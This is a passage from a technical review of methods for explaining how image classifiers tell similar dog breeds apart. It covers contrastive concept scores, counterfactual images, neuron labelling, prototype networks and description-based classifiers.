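| With the person | 0.265 | 0.265 | 1.00 |
| With the black patch | 0.342 | 0.189 | 1.81 |

Covering the corner of the husky photographs with a person eliminated the husky's average lead over the malamute, but covering it with a black patch left the ratio of the two breeds' probabilities almost unchanged. Their combined probability fell by about the same amount in both cases, from 0.580 to 0.530 with the person and to 0.531 with the patch. This is good evidence that hiding part of the photographs didn't cause the shift towards malamute.

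The black-patch control doesn't show that the person caused the shift. Herdt and Otero Baguer had cut the person out of a photograph that the network labelled "malamute", so the cutout may have carried something else from that picture, such as a strip of grass, some fur or its lighting. A black patch also has no edges or texture inside it, so the control couldn't reveal whether another object, such as a garden chair, would have had the same effect. The test used only one person, so the 60 photographs show that the effect holds on average across different huskies, not across different people.

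A stronger version would paste in many people, taken from photographs labelled "malamute", photographs labelled "husky" and pictures without dogs, and would separately paste in objects of the same size for comparison. If all the people shifted the classifier towards "malamute" and the objects didn't, the conclusion would be much safer. Removing people from malamute photographs should then shift the classifier away from "malamute".

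Even with these doubts, the claim that a person beside the dog moves this network towards "malamute" is closer to part of an explicit explanation than anything else in the literature on this pair. Anyone can check whether a photograph contains a person, and the claim predicts which way the network's output will shift. Nobody planted the cue, unlike the snow in the well-known wolf and husky classifier. For a single photograph, a fall in the ratio from 1.86 to 1.00 would change the margin by about 0.6, although averaged probabilities give only a rough idea of the average margin.

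The claim explains little of the decision, though, and can't account for how the network separates the breeds when nobody is in the picture. Herdt and Otero Baguer didn't test the eyes or the grass by altering photographs. The head parts on the husky side also remain almost as hard to interpret as before.

### Beagle against two other hounds

The malamute study added a linear classifier to the network, and this classifier may separate photographs by properties that the network ignores. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) avoids this problem by dividing up the network's own margin. It extracts ten NMF concepts for each class from the penultimate layer of another ResNet-50.

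Let u be the list of concept amounts in a photograph. Multiplying them by the concept directions rebuilds an approximation of the activations, and the rest of the network turns this into logits. Let M(u) be the resulting margin of target class a over foil b. Visser and colleagues use integrated gradients, starting from a baseline with no concepts at all:

CCI_i = u_i × ∫ ∂M(αu)/∂u_i dα, with α running from 0 to 1

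CCI stands for contrastive concept importance. A positive value means that concept i favours the target, and a negative value means that it favours the foil. If the remaining step to the logits is linear, as the last step of these networks normally is, the gradient is the same all along the path and the formula reduces to

CCI_i = u_i (w_a − w_b)·d_i

where d_i is the concept's direction. This is the same product that gives the effect of removing a sparse autoencoder's feature from h. Finer-CAM also explains a difference between logits, but it assigns the difference to places in the picture instead of concepts.

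Each value is the sum of two parts, CCI_i = P_i + Q_i, where P_i is the concept's effect on the target's logit and Q_i is its effect on the foil's logit with the sign reversed. In the invented table of sled-dog properties, the grey fur has P = 6.0 and Q = −5.8, so it is strong evidence for both breeds. The grass, with P = 0.5 and Q = 0.4, is directly contrastive because it raises the target's logit and lowers the foil's.

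Visser and colleagues compared beagles with English foxhounds, one of the pairs their network confuses more often. Several important concepts had large effects on both logits, which partly cancelled in the margin (the difference between the two logits). Concept 9 had a large effect on the beagle logit but a much smaller one on the margin. Concept 2 affected the margin more than the beagle logit and favoured the foxhound, yet a list of reasons for "beagle" would have included it as evidence for the beagle.

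The network confuses beagles with Rhodesian ridgebacks less often than with foxhounds. Several of the same ten concepts raised the beagle logit but barely raised the ridgeback logit, or slightly lowered it, so more of the evidence for "beagle" helped separate it from the ridgeback than from the foxhound. Visser and colleagues suggest that the foxhound is harder to tell from a beagle because fewer concepts separate the two. This fits the results, but they describe only these two comparisons in detail. The explanation also comes close to restating the confusion, since when two breeds have similar logits, the evidence for one must nearly balance the evidence for the other.

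To check the rankings, they removed concepts and measured the margin. One way is to set a concept's amount to zero and rebuild the activations from the others. If the last step is linear, this changes the rebuilt margin by exactly CCI_i, so the result follows from the formula and tests very little. Their other method starts from the original activations a and subtracts whatever lies along the concept's direction:

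a′ = a − (a·d̂)d̂

where d̂ is the direction scaled to length 1. This is a better test because it keeps everything that the ten concepts fail to reproduce, and because concept directions can overlap.

Researchers removed two concepts at a time from the original activations for 202 pairs of classes. Removing the concepts that CCI ranked highest moved the margin further in the predicted direction than removing random ones. CCI also did better than ranking concepts by their importance to the target class alone, especially at finding concepts that favour the foil. This is unsurprising, because a ranking of evidence for "beagle" isn't designed to find evidence for "foxhound".

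Another test asked how specific the concepts are to a pair. After removing the two most contrastive concepts, Visser and colleagues compared the change in the pair's margin with the change in the network's preference for a whole group, such as dogs, over everything else:

specificity = Δ_pair / (Δ_pair + Δ_group)

If the margin between the breeds changes by 1 and the preference for dogs changes by 3, the specificity score is 0.25. For the beagle and the foxhound, specificity was lower when the group was dogs or carnivores than when it was broader. The concepts that did most to separate the breeds were therefore also part of the evidence that the animal was a dog, so removing them to change the breed also weakens that evidence.

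CCI describes the network's own arithmetic more closely than the malamute study does, but its results are harder to put into words. Visser and colleagues illustrate concepts 2 and 9 with crops and refer to them by number, so finding that concept 2 favours the foxhound doesn't tell us what to look for in a hound. They also caution against relying on the exact values, because ten concepts rebuild the activations imperfectly. We therefore don't know how much of the margin the concepts account for. The concepts also come from beagle photographs, so they might miss a property that only foxhounds have.

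The researchers chose to limit the list to six or ten concepts, and a full list of the differences may be longer. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* treats each of 512 neurons in a VGG-16 as a possible concept. It compares similar pictures of a teapot and a vase and lists the concepts found in only one of them. Even in the group of most relevant concepts, the median explanation contained about 17. Teapots and vases are also much easier to tell apart than beagles and foxhounds.

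### Swapping pieces of two dogs

A counterfactual image answers "why not a husky?" with a picture. It shows the same dog, changed just enough for the network to call it a husky. A common way to search for such an image x′, starting from a photograph x, is to minimise

λ_c L(f(x′), y′) + λ_d d(x′, x)

Here L is large when the network f doesn't give the desired answer y′, d measures how far the image has moved from the original, and the two λs set the balance. Without further constraints, this search usually finds an adversarial example, with changes that nobody can see. Researchers therefore have to restrict the search to changes that people can interpret.

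In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) take all the changes from real photographs. They split a network after its last reduction in resolution, where a photograph has become a 7 by 7 grid of activations. To turn one breed into another, they replace cells in the first dog's grid, one at a time, with cells from a photograph of the second breed. At each step, a program picks the replacement that most raises the second breed's probability, favoring cells that show the same body part, and it stops when the network's answer changes.

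They tested this on Stanford Dogs and on the CUB birds, pairing each class with the one the network most often confused it with:

| | VGG-16, dogs | VGG-16, birds | ResNet-50, dogs | ResNet-50, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacements needed | 6.6 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Same body part in both cells, % | 16.4 | 35.3 | 16.7 | 30.2 |
| Cells near a labelled body part, % | 37.5 | 68.5 | 37.2 | 60.3 |

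Replacing about a tenth of the 49 cells was typically enough to change the breed a ResNet-50 predicted. It took more replacements to change predictions for dogs than for birds, which might mean that evidence for a dog's breed is more spread out. But both networks were also more accurate on dogs, so they may have started with larger margins.

The replacements are hard to describe because, in about five out of six cases, the two cells didn't show the same body part. An explanation might amount to putting one dog's ear where another dog's nose was. Some of this mismatch comes from the scoring, because the dog photographs have 24 labelled parts and the bird photographs only 15. Most of the chosen dog cells also weren't near any labelled part, so they could have contained plain coat, which would be informative, or background.

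This method does well on one part of the standard, since every explanation records a change that altered the network's answer. But it shares the main weakness of heatmaps, because it can show that a cell from a husky's cheek tips the decision without showing which property of the cheek matters.

Vandenhende and colleagues used such pictures, with everything but the swapped regions blurred, to teach 25 online workers to distinguish pairs of bird species. The workers then identified 80.5 per cent of new photographs correctly, compared with 76.7 and 77.4 per cent for workers taught with two earlier methods. The study did not test dog breeds or include a group that learned from ordinary photographs.

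### Generating the other breed

In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) change the dog itself using a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures. They add a good deal of noise to a photograph, then have the model remove it in small steps. At each step, they adjust the picture to raise the classifier's probability for the new breed and to keep it close to the original photograph. The diffusion model was trained on ImageNet pictures without any labels.

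ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, recognised a Chesapeake Bay retriever in a photograph with a probability of 0.97. After one edit to the photograph, it classified the dog as a golden retriever with a probability of 0.99, and after another, as a Labrador with a probability of 0.92. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified a keeshond as a chow, with a probability that rounds to 1.00, after its photograph was edited. The edits preserved the overall structure of the photographs.

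These pictures include changes beyond those that tip the decision. In the original picture, the Chesapeake's margin over "golden retriever" was at least about 3.5, since all the other classes shared only 0.03 of the probability. In the new picture, "golden retriever" led the Chesapeake by at least 4.6. The decision changed when the margin crossed zero, and every change after that made the dog a more typical golden retriever. A series of pictures labeled with their margins would show which changes came before the crossing.

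In a user study, 20 researchers in machine learning and related fields looked at 44 generated images from many kinds of classes. On average, they found meaningful features of the new class in 62.0 per cent of the images and considered 34.7 per cent realistic. These figures measure whether the changes match what people expect of a class, which may differ from what the network uses.

Images are more informative when they change in ways people wouldn't expect. When Augustin and colleagues changed pictures into a tench, a kind of fish, human hands and faces appeared, another case of a network using anglers to recognise fish. The same method could test whether human heads really count towards "malamute" in Herdt and Otero Baguer's network. If they do, changing a picture of a husky into a malamute might make a person appear beside the dog.

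With an ordinary classifier, it is less clear whether the picture shows only what that classifier learned about a breed. The gradients of networks such as ConvNeXt are so noisy that they produced almost no visible change. Augustin and colleagues therefore took the gradient of a second, adversarially trained helper network and adjusted it to lie within 30 degrees of the ordinary classifier's gradient. At 15 degrees or less, the pictures often showed no features of the new class. They found that changing the helper made little difference, but *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Farid, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023) found that the helper influences the pictures. A picture of a golden retriever would then mix what the helper learned about the breed with what ConvNeXt learned.

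Farid and colleagues filter the classifier's gradient without a helper. For each patch of the picture, they compare the gradient with the change that a diffusion model, trained to draw particular classes, would make to bring the picture closer to the new class. If the two differ too much, they discard the gradient for that patch. This removes a lot of meaningless noise, but it could also remove the properties that an explanation most needs to reveal. If a classifier associates malamutes with grass and the diffusion model doesn't, the filter may leave the grass out, and the picture will show a more sensible difference between the breeds than the one the classifier uses.

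### One change at a time

A generated golden retriever may differ from the original Chesapeake in colour, coat and face all at once, and the picture doesn't show how much each change contributed. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, try to separate the changes. They describe a picture by its summary z from a large vision network and take a direction v from a sparse autoencoder or a similar list. They then move the summary along that direction alone:

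z′ = z + δv

A diffusion model turns z′ back into a picture, which the classifier then labels. An edit counts only if it changes the classifier's answer and the new picture contains more or less of the chosen feature than the original.

Bender and colleagues demonstrated this on ImageNet's railway freight cars and passenger cars, using a classifier built on DINOv3. The feature that dominated these photographs was "trains", which doesn't help distinguish the two classes. When they ranked features by how often editing them changed the classifier's answer, "tracks" came near the top, with 40 confirmed changes. They treated it as a false cue and retrained the classifier to rely on it less. Average accuracy over groups of photographs with and without the cue rose from 96.4 to 97.2 per cent.

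The edited pictures also showed that the feature had the wrong name. A program had labelled it "tracks", but rails elsewhere in the picture weren't enough to activate it. It responded to a central view down a track receding into the distance. Someone looking only at the strongest examples could easily have accepted the simpler, wrong description.

For malamutes and huskies, the same procedure could produce one picture with paler eyes, another with a narrower muzzle and another with a person beside the dog. Measuring how much each picture changes the margin would give real values to replace the invented ones in the table. But the generator might change two properties at once if they usually go together, as with the pug's muzzle and wrinkles, so someone would have to check the pictures.

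## Can the difference be put into words?

Editing a photograph one property at a time can only test properties that someone has already named. To find those names, some researchers try to describe what an existing network does. Others build a new network that can reach an answer only through example patches, named concepts or written descriptions. The best of these new networks are nearly as accurate on dogs as ordinary ones, but an explanation of their answers doesn't necessarily hold for AlexNet.

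### Testing a concept that a person supplies

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Google researchers introduced in 2018, starts with a concept that the user picks, such as pale eyes. The user collects some photographs that show pale eyes and others that don't, and runs them all through the network. A linear classifier then learns to tell the two sets apart from their activations at one layer. The direction v in which it finds more "pale eyes" is the concept activation vector. For a photograph x, the sensitivity of class c to the concept is

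S_c(x) = ∇z_c(x) · v

where ∇z_c is the gradient of the class's logit with respect to the activations at that layer. The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs for which S_c is positive. A score of 0.9 for "Siberian husky" would mean that, in nine out of ten husky photographs, a small step towards "pale eyes" raises the husky logit.

To compare two breeds, we can replace the logit with the margin. At the last set of activations, h, the margin's sensitivity has the same value, (w_a − w_b)·v, for every photograph, so the score can only be 0 or 1. At earlier layers the score can fall in between. At any layer, the score gives only the direction of the effect and not its size, so a concept with a score of 1 might move the margin by only 0.01.

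*Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual complaints about such vectors: they need hand-picked examples, depend on the choice of layer, and often assume that a concept corresponds to a straight line in activation space. For breeds, I think the examples are the biggest problem. If most of the pale-eyed dogs in the collection are huskies, v may point towards huskies in general, and the test would then show that looking like a husky raises the husky logit. Comparing pale-eyed with brown-eyed Siberian huskies would be much safer.

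Chorna and colleagues' tool compares how often a concept accompanies a class in the photographs with how often a simple classifier detects that concept in each layer. In their example of huskies and wolves, the tool can show that a layer carries information about snow, but not that later layers use that information.

### Labels written by a program

TCAV can only test a guess, so other programs try to write the description, usually for one neuron at a time. MILAN (2022) is a captioning network trained on descriptions that people wrote. CLIP-Dissect (2023) uses CLIP to choose the word that best matches a neuron from a list, such as the 20,000 most common English words. MAIA (2024) uses a language model that can also handle images. The model can look up images that activate the neuron, generate new ones and edit them.

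*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler loop. The program starts with ten ImageNet class names and the neuron's average activation for each. A language model generates a new label from this list, and an image generator makes five pictures of it. The label's score is the neuron's average activation on those pictures. After ten rounds and one attempt at a summary, the program returns the highest-scoring label. For one neuron, it moved from labels such as "pool table" and "dumbbell" to "weightlifting".

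The usual score for such a label is the AUC, the probability that a generated picture of the label activates the neuron more than a random photograph does. For 100 neurons near the output of an ImageNet ResNet-50, LINE's labels averaged 0.97 and CLIP-Dissect's averaged 0.87. Some labels also passed a more direct test. When an image editor removed the volcano or the steam train from a photograph, the neuron with that label lost nearly all its activation.

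An AUC of 0.97 is weak evidence that a label names the right breed. Suppose a neuron responds equally to all dogs and to nothing else, and a program labels it "malamute". Generated images of malamutes will activate it more strongly than the 88.2 per cent of ImageNet photographs that show no dog, and more strongly than about half of the photographs that do. The AUC is then about 0.94, even though the label wrongly excludes every other breed. LINE's average AUC for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, is also 0.94.

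Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, looked for scores that avoid this problem. They use the example of a neuron that responds only to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

| Label | Share of activating pictures that fit the label | Share of pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron | Pictures that do both ÷ pictures that do either |
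|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first score doesn't distinguish "pet" from the overly broad "animal", and the second doesn't distinguish it from the overly narrow "dog". Only the last column separates "pet" from both. Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two general checks, one for labels that are too narrow and one for those that are too broad. Only five of 18 scores in the literature passed both checks, and AUC was not one of them.

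Correlation did pass, so Zaigrajew and colleagues had a second model, SigLIP, rate how well each photograph fits a neuron's label, and correlated the ratings with the neuron's activations. For ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.081 with LINE's labels and 0.033 with CLIP-Dissect's. A correlation of 0.081 accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activation. SigLIP's ratings may be partly responsible for the low correlations, but these labels are still very far from predicting a neuron's activation across ordinary photographs.

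One reason may be that programs tend to describe only a neuron's strongest responses. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that the highest activations account for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect, and that the images behind weaker activations are often very different. They suggest describing a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) describes a neuron in a bird classifier that responded to certain species, to birds of certain colours and to particular body parts. The description that combined all three fitted the neuron best. Descriptions of sparse autoencoder features also have trouble with fine distinctions, as the near-chance results on birds and cars showed.

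### "This looks like that"

In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) built a new network rather than describing an ordinary one. Their ProtoPNet classifies a photograph by comparing parts of it with stored examples, called prototypes. It begins with the convolutional layers of a network such as ResNet-34, which turn the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of activations. It stores ten prototypes for each class. After training, each prototype is the exact list of activations at one grid position in a training photograph, so a person can look at the patch it came from.

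If d is the distance between a prototype and the activations at one position of a new photograph, their similarity is

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a tiny constant. The network keeps each prototype's highest similarity over the 49 positions, and each class score is a weighted sum of these values. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.499 against a stored woodpecker head, and the wing 4.392 against a stored wing.

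Chen and colleagues tested this on cropped pictures of the CUB birds. Accuracy was lower than the ordinary network's with ResNet-34 (79.2 per cent against 82.3) and slightly higher with VGG-16 (76.1 against 74.6).

The comparison is part of the calculation, unlike a heatmap made afterwards. However, "this head looks like that head" leaves unclear whether the network matched the colour, the shape or the length of the beak. It also assumes that the network's measure of similarity agrees with a person's.

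Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that people and ProtoPNet can disagree in both directions about what looks similar. In one experiment, they changed pixels in a bird photograph by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for a person to notice. ProtoPNet then matched the bird's stomach to a stored image of a bird's head with very high similarity, but still named the species correctly.

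In the other experiment, the researchers heavily compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as JPEG files, which leaves faint traces. When they gave the network an uncompressed version of a test photograph, its similarity to the same prototype dropped sharply, although people could hardly tell the two versions apart. The network had learned to use the compression traces, much as the bottle classifier had learned to recognise cameras. But its explanation still showed a matching part of a bird, with no sign that compression had affected the match.

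Hoffmann and colleagues present this as a caution and don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful. Neural networks are known to be vulnerable to noise and compression, and training against them made ProtoPNet more robust but somewhat less accurate. I find the JPEG result more worrying than the head-on-stomach result, because half of a network's training photographs could come from a different source without anyone attacking it.

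### A few concepts per class

A concept bottleneck model comes closer to putting the difference into words. One part of the network predicts properties that people have labelled in the training photographs, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and a second, simple part predicts the class from those properties alone. For dogs, someone would first have to label thousands of photographs for ears, muzzles and coats.

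Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) report in *Take 5* that a ResNet-50 with a bottleneck of 112 properties reached 76.8 per cent accuracy on the CUB birds, against 86.6 for an ordinary ResNet-50. They also cite evidence that the property values carry extra information when the part of the network that predicts the properties is trained together with the part that uses them to choose a class. For example, a network could output 0.93 for "pricked ears" on malamutes and 0.97 on huskies. A reader would take both values to mean "yes", but the second part could use the difference to tell the breeds apart.

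Norrenbrock and colleagues' own network doesn't need labelled properties. They train a ResNet-50 with an extra penalty that encourages its features to respond to different places in the image, then keep only 50 of the 2,048 entries of h. They allow each class an average of five non-zero weights and retrain the rest of the network to fit these restrictions. For two breeds with five weights each, the margin is a sum of at most ten products and a constant, short enough for a person to read in full.

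This change lowered accuracy surprisingly little, from 86.6 to 84.0 per cent on the birds and from 76.1 to 72.8 per cent on all of ImageNet. When each class's five features could come from all 2,048, ImageNet accuracy was 76.7 per cent, slightly above the ordinary network's. The features have no names at first, but naming 50 is a much smaller job than naming 2,048. Norrenbrock and colleagues matched several of them to properties that people use for birds, and someone would still have to work out what the others detect.

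### Six sentences about a malamute

The best result on dogs comes from a network that classifies by matching body parts to written descriptions. For *PEEB* (Pham, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the language model GPT-4 wrote a description of each breed's head, muzzle, ears, body, legs and tail. PEEB finds these six parts in a photograph and converts each into a list of numbers, v_p. A text encoder does the same for each description, giving t_{c,p} for part p of breed c. The breed's logit is the sum of the six dot products, so the margin between breeds a and b is

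z_a − z_b = Σ_p v_p · (t_{a,p} − t_{b,p})

This gives six numbers, one for each part. If GPT-4 had described malamute and husky tails in the same words, the tail would add exactly zero. In one photograph that PEEB correctly labelled a malamute, the ears and body each scored 0.000 against the descriptions of a Cairn terrier.

PEEB identified 92.20 per cent of Stanford Dogs photographs correctly. The table compares it and the other designs with ordinary networks.

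| Design | Photographs | Accuracy, % | Ordinary networks, % | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-34 | Birds, cropped | 79.2 | 82.3 | Chen and colleagues |
| Concept bottleneck, ResNet-50 | Birds | 76.8 | 86.6 | Norrenbrock and colleagues |
| 50 features, five per class | Birds | 84.0 | 86.6 | Norrenbrock and colleagues |
| 50 features, five per class | ImageNet | 72.8 | 76.1 | Norrenbrock and colleagues |
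| PEEB | Birds | 88.8 | 84.3 to 90.1 | Pham and colleagues |
| PEEB | Dogs | 92.2 | 92.3 to 97.0 | Pham and colleagues |

Pham and colleagues also list a ProtoPNet at 77.3 per cent on dogs. PEEB's figure may be inflated in the same way as other Stanford Dogs scores, because its first round of training used dog pictures from the full ImageNet. In a lower-resolution version of PEEB, that training raised accuracy on dogs from 74.17 to 87.37 per cent.

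These designs lose some accuracy, but the larger problem is that their explanations are incomplete. The descriptions are sentences, but a network with 155 million parameters scores how well a muzzle fits "broad muzzle", and nobody has put into words how it does so. The numbers for a part also reflect its surroundings in the photograph, so the score for "ears" may include evidence from the coat.

### Random words do about as well

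A classifier can be given a description and hardly use it. Menon and Vondrick showed in 2023 that CLIP becomes slightly more accurate when each class name comes with descriptions written by GPT-3. CLIP then compares a photograph with several phrases, such as "waffle, which has a round shape", and averages the results, instead of comparing the photograph only with "a photo of a waffle".

Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, replaced the descriptions with random words and characters, such as "foot loud", but kept the class names. They tested this on eight datasets, including the cat and dog breeds of Oxford-IIIT Pet:

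| Text added to the class name | Average of eight datasets, % | Pet breeds, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.34 | 85.06 |
| GPT-3's descriptions of the class | 58.56 | 86.54 |
| Random words and characters | 58.57 | 85.70 |
| The same random GPT-3 descriptions for every class | 58.16 | 87.04 |

On pets, the real descriptions scored less than a point higher than the random words. The highest score came from giving every breed the same handful of descriptions, even though those descriptions can't distinguish one breed from another. Roth and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from averaging over several versions of the prompt. The GPT-3 descriptions are therefore very misleading as an explanation of how CLIP chooses a breed.

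Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, reply that descriptions do help if the right ones are chosen. Their method uses class names to shortlist three candidates for a photograph, then uses labelled examples to find descriptions that CLIP matches to one candidate more than to the others. With the class name counted only once, five selected descriptions per species raised CLIP's accuracy on birds from 51.69 to 53.80 per cent.

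When the names did not count towards the final scores, descriptions as the language model assigned them got only 3.47 per cent of birds right, against 41.53 per cent for the selected ones. These two scores are probably not directly comparable. The method that scored 41.53 per cent only had to choose among three species that had already been shortlisted using the names, while the 3.47 per cent was probably a score over all 200 species, since randomly assigned descriptions scored 0.43 per cent, about what guessing among 200 would give.

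Ma and colleagues provide a more useful comparison by making the same selection from a pool of random text. Accuracy on birds was 52.31 per cent, about 1.5 points lower than with meaningful descriptions. On flowers, random text reached 66.12 per cent and real descriptions 66.37. The selection step can evidently find text that works for CLIP whether or not it makes sense to a reader.

PEEB relies on written descriptions far more than CLIP does. When Pham and colleagues swapped the descriptions between bird species, CLIP's accuracy with GPT-3 descriptions fell only from 53.78 to 52.88 per cent, because the text still included the species' names. PEEB doesn't use names, and its accuracy fell from 64.33 to 0.88 per cent.

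This shows that PEEB depends on the text, but not that it uses the text as a person would. If a network learned a meaningless code for each species, swapping the codes would ruin its accuracy too. Some of PEEB's text may well work like a code, since a manual check of 20 bird species found that 45 per cent of GPT-4's descriptions were inaccurate.

Species absent from training are a better test, because a network can't have learned their codes. On one standard split of the CUB birds, PEEB's accuracy was 41.74 per cent on unseen species and 80.78 per cent on seen ones. Pham and colleagues also added the eastern bluebird to the list of classes by copying the description of the indigo bunting and editing the throat and wings. PEEB then labelled a bluebird photograph correctly. So the words carry some of their ordinary meaning, though apparently less than the accuracy on familiar species suggests.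 An equivalent test for dogs would keep malamutes out of training and add them from a written description.

### Asking a model that can talk

Vision-language models, which take images and answer in text, can name a breed and explain the choice in one reply. *Towards Fine-Grained Recognition with Large Visual Language Models* (2025) reports that they were less accurate than CLIP at fine-grained classification on earlier benchmarks, and attributes this to a poor fit between the image encoder and the language model. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons often covered only a few models or datasets, so this ranking may not hold for the strongest current models.

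Such models can write useful rules about look-alikes. In *Instruction Distillation*, Jindal, Pal and Chowdhury (2026) had small models write three rules for each training photograph: what the class looks like, how it differs from similar classes, and which class people might confuse it with, including a visual check to tell the two apart. To classify a new photograph, the program finds the most similar training photographs and gives the model their labels and rules instead of the pictures.

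On pet breeds, with text from ten similar photographs, accuracy was 85.5 per cent with the three rules, 78.6 per cent with an ordinary caption and 65.7 per cent with a single description per class. The captions also came with labels, so the labels alone can't explain the advantage of the rules. But given Roth and colleagues' result, I would also want to see a test with the same labels and wrong rules.

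The reason a model gives may not be what produced its answer. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) found that vision-language models lost little accuracy on common benchmarks when the images were badly degraded. The models also often answered confidently that an object was there after an editor had removed it. Similarly, a model could identify a malamute from the snow and the harness, then mention its brown eyes because text about malamutes usually does. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) also found that a model's accuracy does not always indicate whether a piece of evidence supports the right candidate. Even an accurate explanation from one of these models would describe that model's choice, not ResNet-50's.

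### Must there be an account in words?

Training pushes a network towards the right label but doesn't favour cues that are few or easy to name. A network could therefore separate two breeds with 400 cues that each move the margin by 0.01. Together they could move it by 4, but an explanation that named ten of them would account for only 0.1. Oikarinen and Weng's finding about weak activations is consistent with this, as is the aircraft study, in which switching off single features hardly changed the margin.

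Some cues, such as JPEG traces and non-robust features, may also have no ordinary name. This part of the argument seems weaker to me, because people easily described the JPEG traces once they knew where to look. The number of cues is a more serious obstacle, since naming each one wouldn't shorten the list.

However, people already say a great deal about how breeds differ, both in kennel clubs' written standards and in the reasons judges give. One sentence about ears is most of what someone needs to tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier. Such material helped the amateurs in Shankar and colleagues' study match a good network, though they also practised on many photographs. PEEB is stronger evidence that the differences can be put into words, because its only information about a breed when it classifies a photo is six written descriptions. The network with five features per class shows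 that high accuracy doesn't require hundreds of separate cues in the last step.

These results make it very likely that a fairly short description can separate most breeds. They don't show that an ordinary ResNet-50 uses anything like that description, because two classifiers can give the same labels to nearly every photograph using different methods. Breed standards are also written for readers who can already recognise a broad muzzle, and how a network recognises one may be the hardest part to describe.

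A more direct test would be to train a description-based classifier to reproduce ResNet-50's margins instead of the correct labels. If six descriptions per breed could predict those margins on new photographs, including those ResNet-50 gets wrong, they would capture much of what it computes. If they predicted only its correct answers, they would probably be describing the dogs rather than what ResNet-50 computes. The descriptions would also have to pass the tests with swapped text and unseen breeds, since the trained classifier could be using them as arbitrary labels, regardless of their meaning.
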